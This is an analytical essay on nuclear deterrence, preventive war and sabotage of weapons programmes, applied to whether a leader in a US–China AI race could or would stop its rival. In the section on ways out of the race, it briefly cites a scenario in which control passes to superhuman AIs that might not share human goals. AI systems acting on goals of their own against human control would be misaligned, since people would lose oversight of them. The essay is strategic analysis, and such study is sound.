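The two-move game shows why a milder threat can be better. Suppose the threatener prepares a limited response that costs it 15 and costs the challenger 30. The threatener now prefers punishing to giving way, which would cost it 20. The challenger can expect punishment with near certainty, when a 25% chance would be enough to deter it. But if holding back costs the challenger 50, this response will never deter it, because it would rather be punished. That leaves an AI leader in an awkward position. The responses a president would readily order may be too mild to stop a rival that fears subjugation, while the ones severe enough to stop it may be those that no president would order. (Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, known as MAIM, have to find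 something between the two.)

### Making a reluctant threat believable

Ellsberg's March 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND later reprinted (Ellsberg 1968), observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. Ellsberg listed four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He added that Hitler had managed the last of these by being irrational.

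The most direct way to make a threat credible, among those Schelling analysed, is to give up the choice not to carry it out. A driver can make others give way by going too fast to stop. According to Schelling, American troops in Europe served a similar purpose, because the Soviets could not attack without killing them and drawing the United States into the war, whether or not it wanted to fight. But a country that has really given up its choice will also have to fight if it has misjudged the challenger, or if the challenger never got the message.

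A forfeit leaves the choice open but makes giving way worse for the threatener. A president might, for instance, make a public promise that he would look like a coward for breaking. In the two-move game, punishing is the better option only if the forfeit is greater than 80. If it is only 50, the threatener still gives way and loses 70 instead of 20. Half-hearted public commitments can therefore leave leaders worse off without making them any more believable.

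Delegation means giving the decision to someone who would want to punish. Schelling's examples include giving the authority to sadists and passing one's claims to an insurance company. A government might let a military commander decide, or in an extreme case a machine. This makes the threat more credible to the extent that the delegate is less reluctant than the government to carry it out, but that same willingness might lead the delegate to start a war the government would have avoided.

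A state can also build a reputation by carrying out small threats so that others will believe its large ones. This can mean fighting over places it does not much care about, and observers may draw a different lesson from the one it intended. A reputation is also useful only if more confrontations will follow. Selten illustrated this in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, in turn. The store wants to start a ruinous price war against the first competitor to frighten off the others. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so it will give way there. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Economists later showed that the store can sustain a reputation if its competitors think there is even a small chance that it enjoys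 price wars. In an AI race, though, the leader may face only one confrontation that matters. If it expects to dominate for good afterwards, it has little use for a reputation, and its rival knows that.

Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls and keeps the risk going until the challenger complies. The threatener does not claim that it will choose war. Somebody in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not be believed, but may be if they start rocking the boat. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any given day, and that its owner could not switch off until the enemy had complied. He thought that limited wars and crises worked this way, because each of them could escalate through panic, false alarms or misunderstanding.

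A risk that the threatener does not control is harder for the enemy to discount than a deliberately vague hint of retaliation. The enemy can discount the hint if it is confident about what the threatener would choose.

Threatening a risk of punishment can also be worthwhile when threatening certain punishment is not. Schelling made this point by assuming that a threat of any size might fail, perhaps because the challenger cannot control its own agencies. In the two-move game, the threatener loses 20 if it makes no threat. If it commits itself to certain punishment, it loses 100 whenever the threat fails, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 20%. If it commits itself to a one-in-ten chance of war, it loses 28 on average when the threat fails, so the threat is worth making if the chance of failure is below about 71%. A one-in-ten chance is just enough to deter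 a challenger that loses nothing by holding back. If holding back costs the challenger 50, the threatener has to create a 60% risk, and the acceptable chance of failure falls to about 29%.

The risk has to be real, and it falls on the threatener too. Schelling gave the example of a 1% chance of disaster for each week that the enemy fails to comply, which compounds to about 41% over a year. A president who would refuse to order an attack might agree to start such a process, since each week's risk is small. This is a real gap in the argument that reluctant leaders cannot make effective threats. But in most real crises the president could also stop the process, and would be under growing pressure to do so.

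### Deterrence without a credible plan

Deterrence depends on what the target believes, so a threat that nobody would carry out can still deter. Gwern's view, put strongly, would rule this out. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised both presidents never to start a nuclear war under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. NATO continued to threaten to start one if the Soviets overran its conventional defences. If McNamara was right, the central Western threat of the 1960s was a stated strategy that neither president would have executed, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of this.

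Even a small chance of punishment may deter when the punishment is terrible. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called this effect "existential deterrence" in 1983. He argued that large nuclear arsenals deter simply by existing, whatever the official plans for using them, because no leader could be confident that a war between their owners would stop short of catastrophe. The threshold formula supports him up to a point. If the challenger stands to gain 10 from proceeding and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, and loses nothing by holding back, a one-in-a-thousand chance of war is enough to deter it.

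Schelling had offered a similar explanation for Soviet caution in the 1950s, which puzzled people who doubted that the United States would really carry out massive retaliation. He suggested that the Soviets also faced an unstated threat of accidental war, which became more likely each time a crisis put both countries' forces on alert. That risk remained even if they concluded that Eisenhower would never order retaliation.

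Some strategists thought this view was too confident. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a RAND analysis, attacked the earlier theory of "minimum" deterrence, which holds that a modest nuclear force is enough. It argued that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not guarantee retaliation destructive enough to deter a deliberate Soviet attack in plausible circumstances. That objection concerns how much damage the surviving weapons could do, so it applies to Bundy's view only if the arsenals are vulnerable. A more direct objection is that nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on their owners' possessions. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although only Britain had nuclear weapons. Argentina's government evidently thought there was almost no chance of nuclear retaliation, and it was surely right.

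The more important reply, for an AI race, is that deterrence also depends on what the challenger would lose by holding back. In Bundy's cases the Soviet Union could leave West Germany alone and carry on as before. If the challenger would instead lose 5,000 by holding back, half as much as it would lose in a nuclear war, the chance of war would have to be about 50% to deter it, instead of one in a thousand. Faint doubts about the threatener's restraint would then not be enough. An AI leader could probably rely on existential deterrence to protect its own territory, but could not expect it to make a frightened rival give up.

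Existential deterrence also favours the rival. A nuclear-armed rival can deter an attack on its data centres without proving that it would retaliate, provided that the leader can tolerate the alternative to attacking. In the two-move game, the leader loses only 20 under that alternative. Uncertainty about nuclear war therefore tends to favour whichever side wants to preserve the status quo, which in this dispute is the country that wants to keep building.

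### Why compelling is harder than deterring

If the rival is already building AGI, the leader has to make it stop. This is compellence, which strategists usually consider harder than deterrence. Schelling explained the difference with two cars. If I park across your road, you have to decide whether to hit me, and I can wait. If you threaten to ram me unless I move, the decision to collide is still yours. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. Schelling thought that such threats often require the threatener to start inflicting harm, or creating risk, and to continue until the target gives in.

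A state usually also loses more by complying when it is compelled than when it is deterred. It has to give up something in public and may suspect that further demands will follow, whereas a deterred state can say it never intended to attack. In the formula, this means a larger *s*. Kennedy got Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but he made it easier for Khrushchev to agree by promising not to invade the island and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

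In a 2013 article, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from states without nuclear weapons. They extended the argument with case studies in a 2017 book. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for seizing what a state wants, and that a nuclear attack would do the attacker serious military and political harm that the object of the dispute seldom justifies. They accept that nuclear weapons can help with deterrence, because the stakes there are usually higher for the state making the threat.

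Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons the same year. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. The two results are compatible in principle, because Kroenig compared nuclear powers with each other and counted success in crises generally, including those in which a state was defending what it had. His sample is also small, and a handful of Cold War confrontations recur in it.

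Sechser and Fuhrmann's data also have limits, because they include only threats explicit enough for historians to find. A weak state might concede to a nuclear power before receiving such a threat, which would leave unusually stubborn targets in the sample. But this does not help an AI leader much, because a nuclear-armed rival that fears subjugation would not concede early.

North Korea, a far weaker country than China, is a recent example of such a target. War on the Rocks described an exchange in which the United States pressed North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme, and North Korea threatened responses that could lead to a large war. Neither government said exactly what it would do. North Korea kept its weapons despite Washington's overwhelming military superiority.

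## Military superiority that went unused, and cases where it was used

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was in a position like that of Gwern's imagined winner. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and many Americans expected the Soviet Union to build its own. The US government neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum to preserve its monopoly. Later governments faced similar decisions over nuclear programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and some of them attacked.

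### What the atomic monopoly amounted to

The American nuclear arsenal was tiny at first, and estimates of its size differ. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental organisation, gives higher figures than Avey (2019) does in *Tempting Fate*, a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them.

| Year | Warheads (Avey) | Warheads (NRDC) |
|---|---:|---:|
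| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

On either count the United States had at most a few dozen bombs before 1948, after which the stockpile grew quickly.

The United States would also have had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. From 1946 until mid-1948, according to Avey, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. These bombers all belonged to one group in New Mexico and had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so a stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb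 to destroy the target.

The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, but it could deter an American attack by threatening to retaliate against Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought it could do so in two.

The American military doubted that atomic bombing would win a war against the Soviet Union. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). In the war plan they approved that December, the chiefs expected to lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight back onto the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

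### The Baruch Plan and Berlin

The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly to negotiate a permanent settlement. An official report in early 1946 proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, including uranium mining, and that the United States eventually give up its bombs. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservative senators trusted, to present the proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

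The Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the Baruch Plan's real purpose was to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States". According to American Scientist, Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject. The talks failed. Washington had attached no threat to its offer, so Stalin could refuse it and keep working on a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, which fits Gwern's premise that the first success spurs the rival on.

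Stalin challenged the monopoly more directly in June 1948, when Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and waterways into West Berlin. He hoped to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Europe. The bombers looked like a nuclear threat, but Holloway notes that they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs and that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack.

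Stalin was still careful. His forces left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars that guided the planes, and even allowed food and coal into West Berlin from the Soviet zone. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of a West German state. Avey thinks fear of the bomb contributed to this restraint, although he acknowledges there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin.

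Stalin told his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us", and in diplomacy he adopted what he called a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway concludes that the American monopoly made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because a concession might look like weakness and invite further pressure. An AI leader that counted on its lead to win concessions could likewise find its rival less willing to compromise.

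### A decisive advantage declined, or no decisive advantage

On one reading of these four years, the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. The small stockpile was partly a result of that choice, since the country demobilised after 1945 and did not run its bomb factories as if it meant to fight. A government intent on keeping its monopoly would have built more bombs and trained more crews. It would only have needed to make Stalin accept inspectors, not to destroy the Soviet Union, and destroying a few cities might have been enough.

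On the other reading, the advantage was never decisive. A threat to destroy a few cities might not have swayed Stalin, whose country had recently survived a German invasion that killed more than 20 million of its people. In a war, American bombers would have had to get past Soviet fighters, and the Red Army would have marched west.

The second reading seems stronger for the years up to 1948. It also helps explain why waiting looked sensible. American officials expected to have more bombs the next year, and the Soviets still to have none, so they had a reason to put off any showdown. The Soviet test came several years before the CIA thought it probable. A leader whose lead is growing always has this reason to wait, and may discover only afterwards that the best moment has passed. An AI leader that expected its systems to keep improving themselves would be in the same position.

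The shortage of bombs explains less about the years that followed. NRDC counts 1,436 American warheads in 1953, when the Soviet Union probably had no more than a tenth as many. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (*International Security*, winter 1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that American officials took preventive war more seriously, and for longer, than most historians had realised. He found that they were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became more willing to risk war once rearmament had strengthened their position. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to Secretary of State Dulles whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. His administration had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955.

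By then the United States could have done the Soviet Union terrible damage, but Soviet bombers could have hit Western Europe and perhaps some American cities. There may never have been a time when an attack would have been both reliable and safe. What looks like a lack of will in this case was partly good judgement about what the weapons could do.

### Who wanted a preventive war

Nearly every discussion of this period quotes John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He supposedly added that if the bombing was to be at five o'clock, he would prefer one o'clock. The source is his obituary in Life magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957). Blair dates the remark to 1950 but does not say who heard it. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949 and, according to Holloway, had enough plutonium for a third bomb by the end of December.

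The monopoly was already over when von Neumann made the remark, so he was not proposing to use it, as people often assume. Blair separately reports that after the defeat of Germany and Japan, von Neumann had urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. Gwern's comparison with von Neumann still holds, but the evidence for it is this less famous sentence.

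Von Neumann was not the only advocate of preventive war. *Nuclear monopoly* (Quester, 2000), the fullest study of why the United States did not strike before 1949, devotes a chapter to such advocates, including Winston Churchill, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. It also includes the physicist Leo Szilard, though this is disputed. The military historian Gian Gentile found that the idea was widespread after the war and influenced planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first violated a powerful American ideal.

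Russell made the most carefully argued case for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons. According to Blackwell's summary in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, he wanted the threat to bring about a world government, and he would have been prepared to carry it out. He thought a one-sided nuclear war would be dreadful, but that a later war with hydrogen bombs on both sides would be far worse.

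Suppose a preventive war would have killed 20 million people and a later thermonuclear war 400 million. With these invented numbers, the preventive war saves lives on average only if it makes the later war less likely by more than five percentage points. That threshold is low if the attack ends the danger for good, but Quester considered a preventive war "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have started again and other countries could have built bombs too, so the winner would have had to keep policing the world indefinitely.

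Quester also argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. This is close to Gwern's fourth premise, that the winner would decline to give the order. The phrase "in cold blood" matters because the United States burned Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, during a war that Japan had started. In 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would do so if necessary. He seems to have meant this for a war the Soviets had started, but he was unwilling to start one himself.

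The best-known official rejection of preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, led the team that wrote a review of American strategy from February to April 1950, as *America's Cold Warrior* describes. The review, *NSC-68* (1950), called for a large military build-up but proposed to change the world situation "by means short of war". It argued that an atomic attack probably would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Eurasia. It also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would find responsibility for it "morally corrosive". Nitze's team evidently thought that preventive war would fail and that the country ought not to wage it even if it might succeed. The document therefore supports both readings of the monopoly, and we cannot tell from it whether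 the moral objection would have prevailed if the team had expected an attack to work.

Truman's conduct a few months later suggests that the second reason mattered. In August 1950 his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans might have to become "aggressors for peace". The administration disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. By then the United States had roughly 300 or more atomic bombs and was already fighting in Korea.

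### Whether pressing the lead would have prevented a worse race

Matthew Gentzel, an analyst of technology and strategy, has defended a milder course than von Neumann's. He argues that if the United States had kept racing after 1945 instead of demobilising, it might have gained enough negotiating leverage to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power. The world could then have avoided the huge arsenals of the later Cold War, and the Soviet Union might have spent less on weapons. More generally, he argues that a country may do well to start a race it can win if a worse race is otherwise inevitable.

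Gentzel distinguishes between racing to have a capability and racing to deploy it. A country with the talent and industry to win might build just enough to show its rival that competing would be pointless, then use the technology for peaceful purposes. The rival would give up without being attacked. He adds that the advantage must look lasting. If it looks temporary, the rival speeds up, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

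The atomic monopoly did not meet that condition. Stalin's scientists knew from espionage and from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and they correctly believed they could build one within a few years. More American bombs would have given them more reason to hurry. "Leverage" also has to come from something the rival fears. If it came from the threat of attack, Truman's reluctance to attack would have weakened it. Gentzel has since conceded that critics can reasonably contest the example and that he would now rely on it less. His principle is more plausible where a rival can see that it will never catch up, but advocates and critics of an AI race disagree about whether that would happen.

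### China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994

The United States had a second chance to stop a rival in the early 1960s, with a far better arsenal. It had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and China was preparing to test its first. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified files to reconstruct the American debate over whether to intervene. In 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by the Chinese programme, had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also examined air strikes and covert sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and China tested its bomb a month later.

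A shortage of bombs cannot explain why Johnson did not attack. The planners were unsure that they had found all the Chinese nuclear facilities, and expected an attack to delay the Chinese program by only a few years. One State Department study also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. Johnson was weeks away from an election in which he was presenting himself as the candidate less likely to start a nuclear war. This case comes closer to the pattern Gwern describes than the American nuclear monopoly does, and China is now America's main competitor in AI.

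Gwern's favourite example is North Korea. In the spring of 1994, its technicians began removing fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site, and the defense secretary, William Perry, was confident that it would work. But North Korea could retaliate with thousands of artillery pieces, many of them within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, not counting civilians.

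President Clinton was considering sending reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung was willing to negotiate. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and by 2025 outside analysts thought it had about 50.

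In Gwern's account, the United States weighed the likely harm of using its superiority, decided against it, and kept postponing the problem for about three decades until it was too late. This describes the outcome fairly, but it is less fair to the decision made in 1994, when the alternative to postponement was probably a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. The freeze also kept the Yongbyon plutonium out of weapons for eight years, a longer delay than most bombing raids have achieved. The weaker decisions came later, when North Korea had left the agreement and American governments found no effective replacement. By then they also had to worry about the bombs North Korea might already have made.

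North Korea deterred a US attack in 1994 with conventional artillery that could reach Seoul. A rival can deter an attack without nuclear weapons if it can harm something the attacker values.

### Stuxnet

A government that does not want to bomb a nuclear programme may try to sabotage it secretly. American and Israeli agencies wrote the Stuxnet malware to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. It took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed the rotors' speed so that they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. A programming error let the malware spread beyond Natanz, and security researchers discovered it that June.

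Gwern treats Stuxnet as an example of the weak measures that governments are willing to order. Its designers limited it to a few targets and it killed nobody, yet it still required the personal involvement of Presidents Bush and Obama and was nearly cancelled. Neither the United States nor Israel used the delay it caused to settle the matter permanently. Iran kept enriching uranium and became angrier and more suspicious. Gwern thinks Iran had no bomb because it did not want one enough, and that Stuxnet made little difference.

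The critic in the LessWrong exchange had offered Stuxnet as evidence of boldness, and that view has some merit too, since nobody had previously used computer code to destroy another country's industrial equipment on this scale. The Americans also had a more modest purpose than Gwern's standard allows for. They wanted to gain time for sanctions and talks, and to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Israel held off for another 15 years, though it is hard to say how much Stuxnet contributed.

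Negotiation then set the programme back much further than the malware had. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The sabotage and the agreement had each delayed the programme only temporarily.

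### Governments that did attack

Israel has been much more willing than the United States to attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid, but Israel suffered no serious punishment.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but its effect on the programme is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret and much more determined effort to enrich uranium. Foreign governments badly underestimated that effort until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. UN inspectors, backed by the victors, then found the facilities and destroyed them.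 Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait if Osirak had survived. Both claims could be true, since an attack can delay a weapons programme by several years and also make the target try harder.

Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor is the clearest success. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building the reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined and proposed diplomacy, partly because American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme. Israel destroyed it on 6 September and said nothing about the strike in public for more than ten years. The secrecy worked because Syria also wanted it, and it allowed President Assad to deny that there had been a reactor and to avoid retaliating.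 Syria cleared the site, and no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor.

Iran was a harder target when it was attacked in June 2025, because it had dispersed its facilities, buried the enrichment plant at Fordow deep under a mountain, and built up a large missile force. Israel attacked on 13 June, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists and bombing nuclear sites. Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan. Iran gave warning before retaliating with missiles against an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

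The American attack on Iran is strong evidence against any claim that governments will never use force to stop a rival's programme. American presidents had put off such an attack for about 20 years, and a prediction in 2024 that the next president would do the same would have been wrong. Circumstances had changed as well as the president, because during 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence, which made an attack less dangerous. Once Israel had gained control of the skies, the American part of the operation took a single night.

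Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated early on, with low confidence, that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. The fate of Iran's enriched uranium was more uncertain. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing destroyed a great deal of equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

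On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April but still had to negotiate over the enriched uranium.

### What separates the cases

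| Target | Could it retaliate? | Did success look likely? | What the stronger side did | Did the programme end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes, by invading Western Europe | No | Offered international control | No |
| China, 1964 | To some extent, against Asian neighbours | For a delay only | Nothing | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | Yes, against Seoul | Yes, at the known site | Negotiated a freeze | No, frozen for eight years |
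| Iran, Stuxnet | To some extent | For a delay only | Secret sabotage | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Hardly | Yes | Bombed the reactor | No, it went underground |
| Syria, 2007 | To some extent, but it chose not to | Yes | Bombed the reactor | Apparently |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes, though weakened | Yes, at the known sites | Bombed the main sites | No, a second war followed |

In these cases, states mostly attacked when the target had little ability to retaliate and held back when it had more. Confidence of success explains their decisions less well, because Perry was confident about striking Yongbyon and Clinton still hesitated. But there are only seven cases, and historians choose them because something dramatic happened or nearly did. The table also leaves out programmes abandoned under quieter pressure, such as those Taiwan and South Korea gave up when the United States, their protector, insisted.

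Only one programme in the table, Syria's, seems to have ended because of an attack. It depended on a single reactor that Syria could not easily replace. Iraq's programme survived the loss of the Osirak reactor because Iraq kept the knowledge and the ambition, and it ended only after a lost war and intrusive inspections. A large AI programme would have many sites and thousands of people who know how to rebuild, so it would resemble Iraq's or Iran's programme more than Syria's. The attacks that governments have been willing to order have mostly just delayed programmes, so a leader in the AI race that relied on them would have to be ready to attack again.

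Israel's leaders bombed Osirak believing that one or two nuclear bombs could destroy their small country, while Truman and Johnson thought the United States could live with a nuclear-armed rival. If an American president saw a Chinese AGI as a similar threat to the country's existence, Truman's restraint would be a poor guide to that president's actions. However, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the countries Israel bombed had none. No government has ever launched a large attack on a nuclear-armed state to stop it from developing a technology.

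## What the leading state could do with its lead

Gwern put the lead of an AI race's winner at one year, or two at most. Current estimates suggest that the United States would have a shorter lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of capability. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

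CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The gap may be smaller in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between the best models anyone can download and the best that developers keep private. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by CAISI and AISI in which a third Chinese model beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but still fell well short of the leading American models.

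Other measures show almost no gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. A few percentage points on a test can still take months to gain, so the two findings may not conflict. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The estimated gap in months therefore depends on whether analysts compare the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it or just below it. All these estimates leave out systems that companies have built but not released.

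### From better models to a stronger army

A seven-month lead in AI models does not give a country an equal lead in military power, because armed forces usually need years to buy and test weapons and train people to use them. A country with slightly weaker models might also have more chips to run them on, or more factories to build what they design.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks even a short lead could be overwhelming. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares it with the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster than normal, a country would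 need a lead of two to three years to match the coalition's advantage, while a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress.

He adds that if AI systems improve themselves fast enough, even a few months could be decisive, perhaps because the leader could shut down the other side's armed forces by hacking them. That is possible, but the comparison with Iraq doesn't support it. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons, whereas an AI leader would start with designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. (Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those as well.)

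### Cyberattacks and bombing

Nick Marsh describes four ways out of an AI race in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. The United States could build a decisive advantage that humans control, then impose its will on China. It could hand control to superhuman AIs earlier, although they might not share human goals. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps as far as a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal late in the race. Marsh does not think any of these is a good position, and he would much prefer an agreement before the race gets that far.

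A president who wanted to impose American will on China's AI projects would probably consider a cyberattack first. Hackers would have to get into well-guarded networks and damage something that takes a long time to replace. A laboratory can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, but it may wait months for new electrical transformers or cooling equipment. To keep China from ever finishing, the attacks would have to add at least a month of delay every month.

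The American president could secretly approve cyberattacks on China, and changes to American law and policy in 2018 made it easier for the military to operate inside foreign networks. China could disconnect its most important computers, restore what it had lost, and retaliate. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had already gained footholds in the country's energy, water and transport systems, apparently to be able to disrupt those systems in a crisis.

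A limited attack like Stuxnet therefore seems quite likely. A campaign big enough to stop a whole national programme seems much less likely, because it would be hard to deny and would give China a reason to use those footholds. Marsh expects sabotage to gain much less time than a deal would, and thinks it could plausibly start a third world war.

Bombing would do more lasting damage. Finding the targets might be easier than finding China's nuclear facilities was in 1964. Big data centres give off a lot of heat, and Marsh thinks American intelligence could locate a high proportion of the world's computing power without foreign help. But the sites are deep inside China, which has modern air defences and could move chips out of them if it expected an attack.

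A president can order air strikes without a vote in Congress, as Trump did against Iran in June 2025. China could respond with missiles against American bases or data centres. It could also attack Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and so cut off the leading state's supply. Strikes on China are the option a president would be least likely to order, unless he believed he could destroy China's nuclear forces at the same time.

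### Inspections from a position of strength

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that reaching powerful AI first would not be enough, even if the American system were safe. In 2025 he proposed that the United States aim to "contain and verify". It would have to keep China from ever reaching certain capabilities and be able to check that China had given up pursuing them.

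Adler gives the example of an AI that can disrupt nuclear command and control. If a Chinese system could disrupt America's even a small percentage of the time, the United States would take little comfort in being able to disrupt China's more reliably, because that ability would not protect it from the Chinese system. The leader would therefore want its rival to stop developing such AI, not just to stay behind. Adler points out that China has the same interest in containing American AI.

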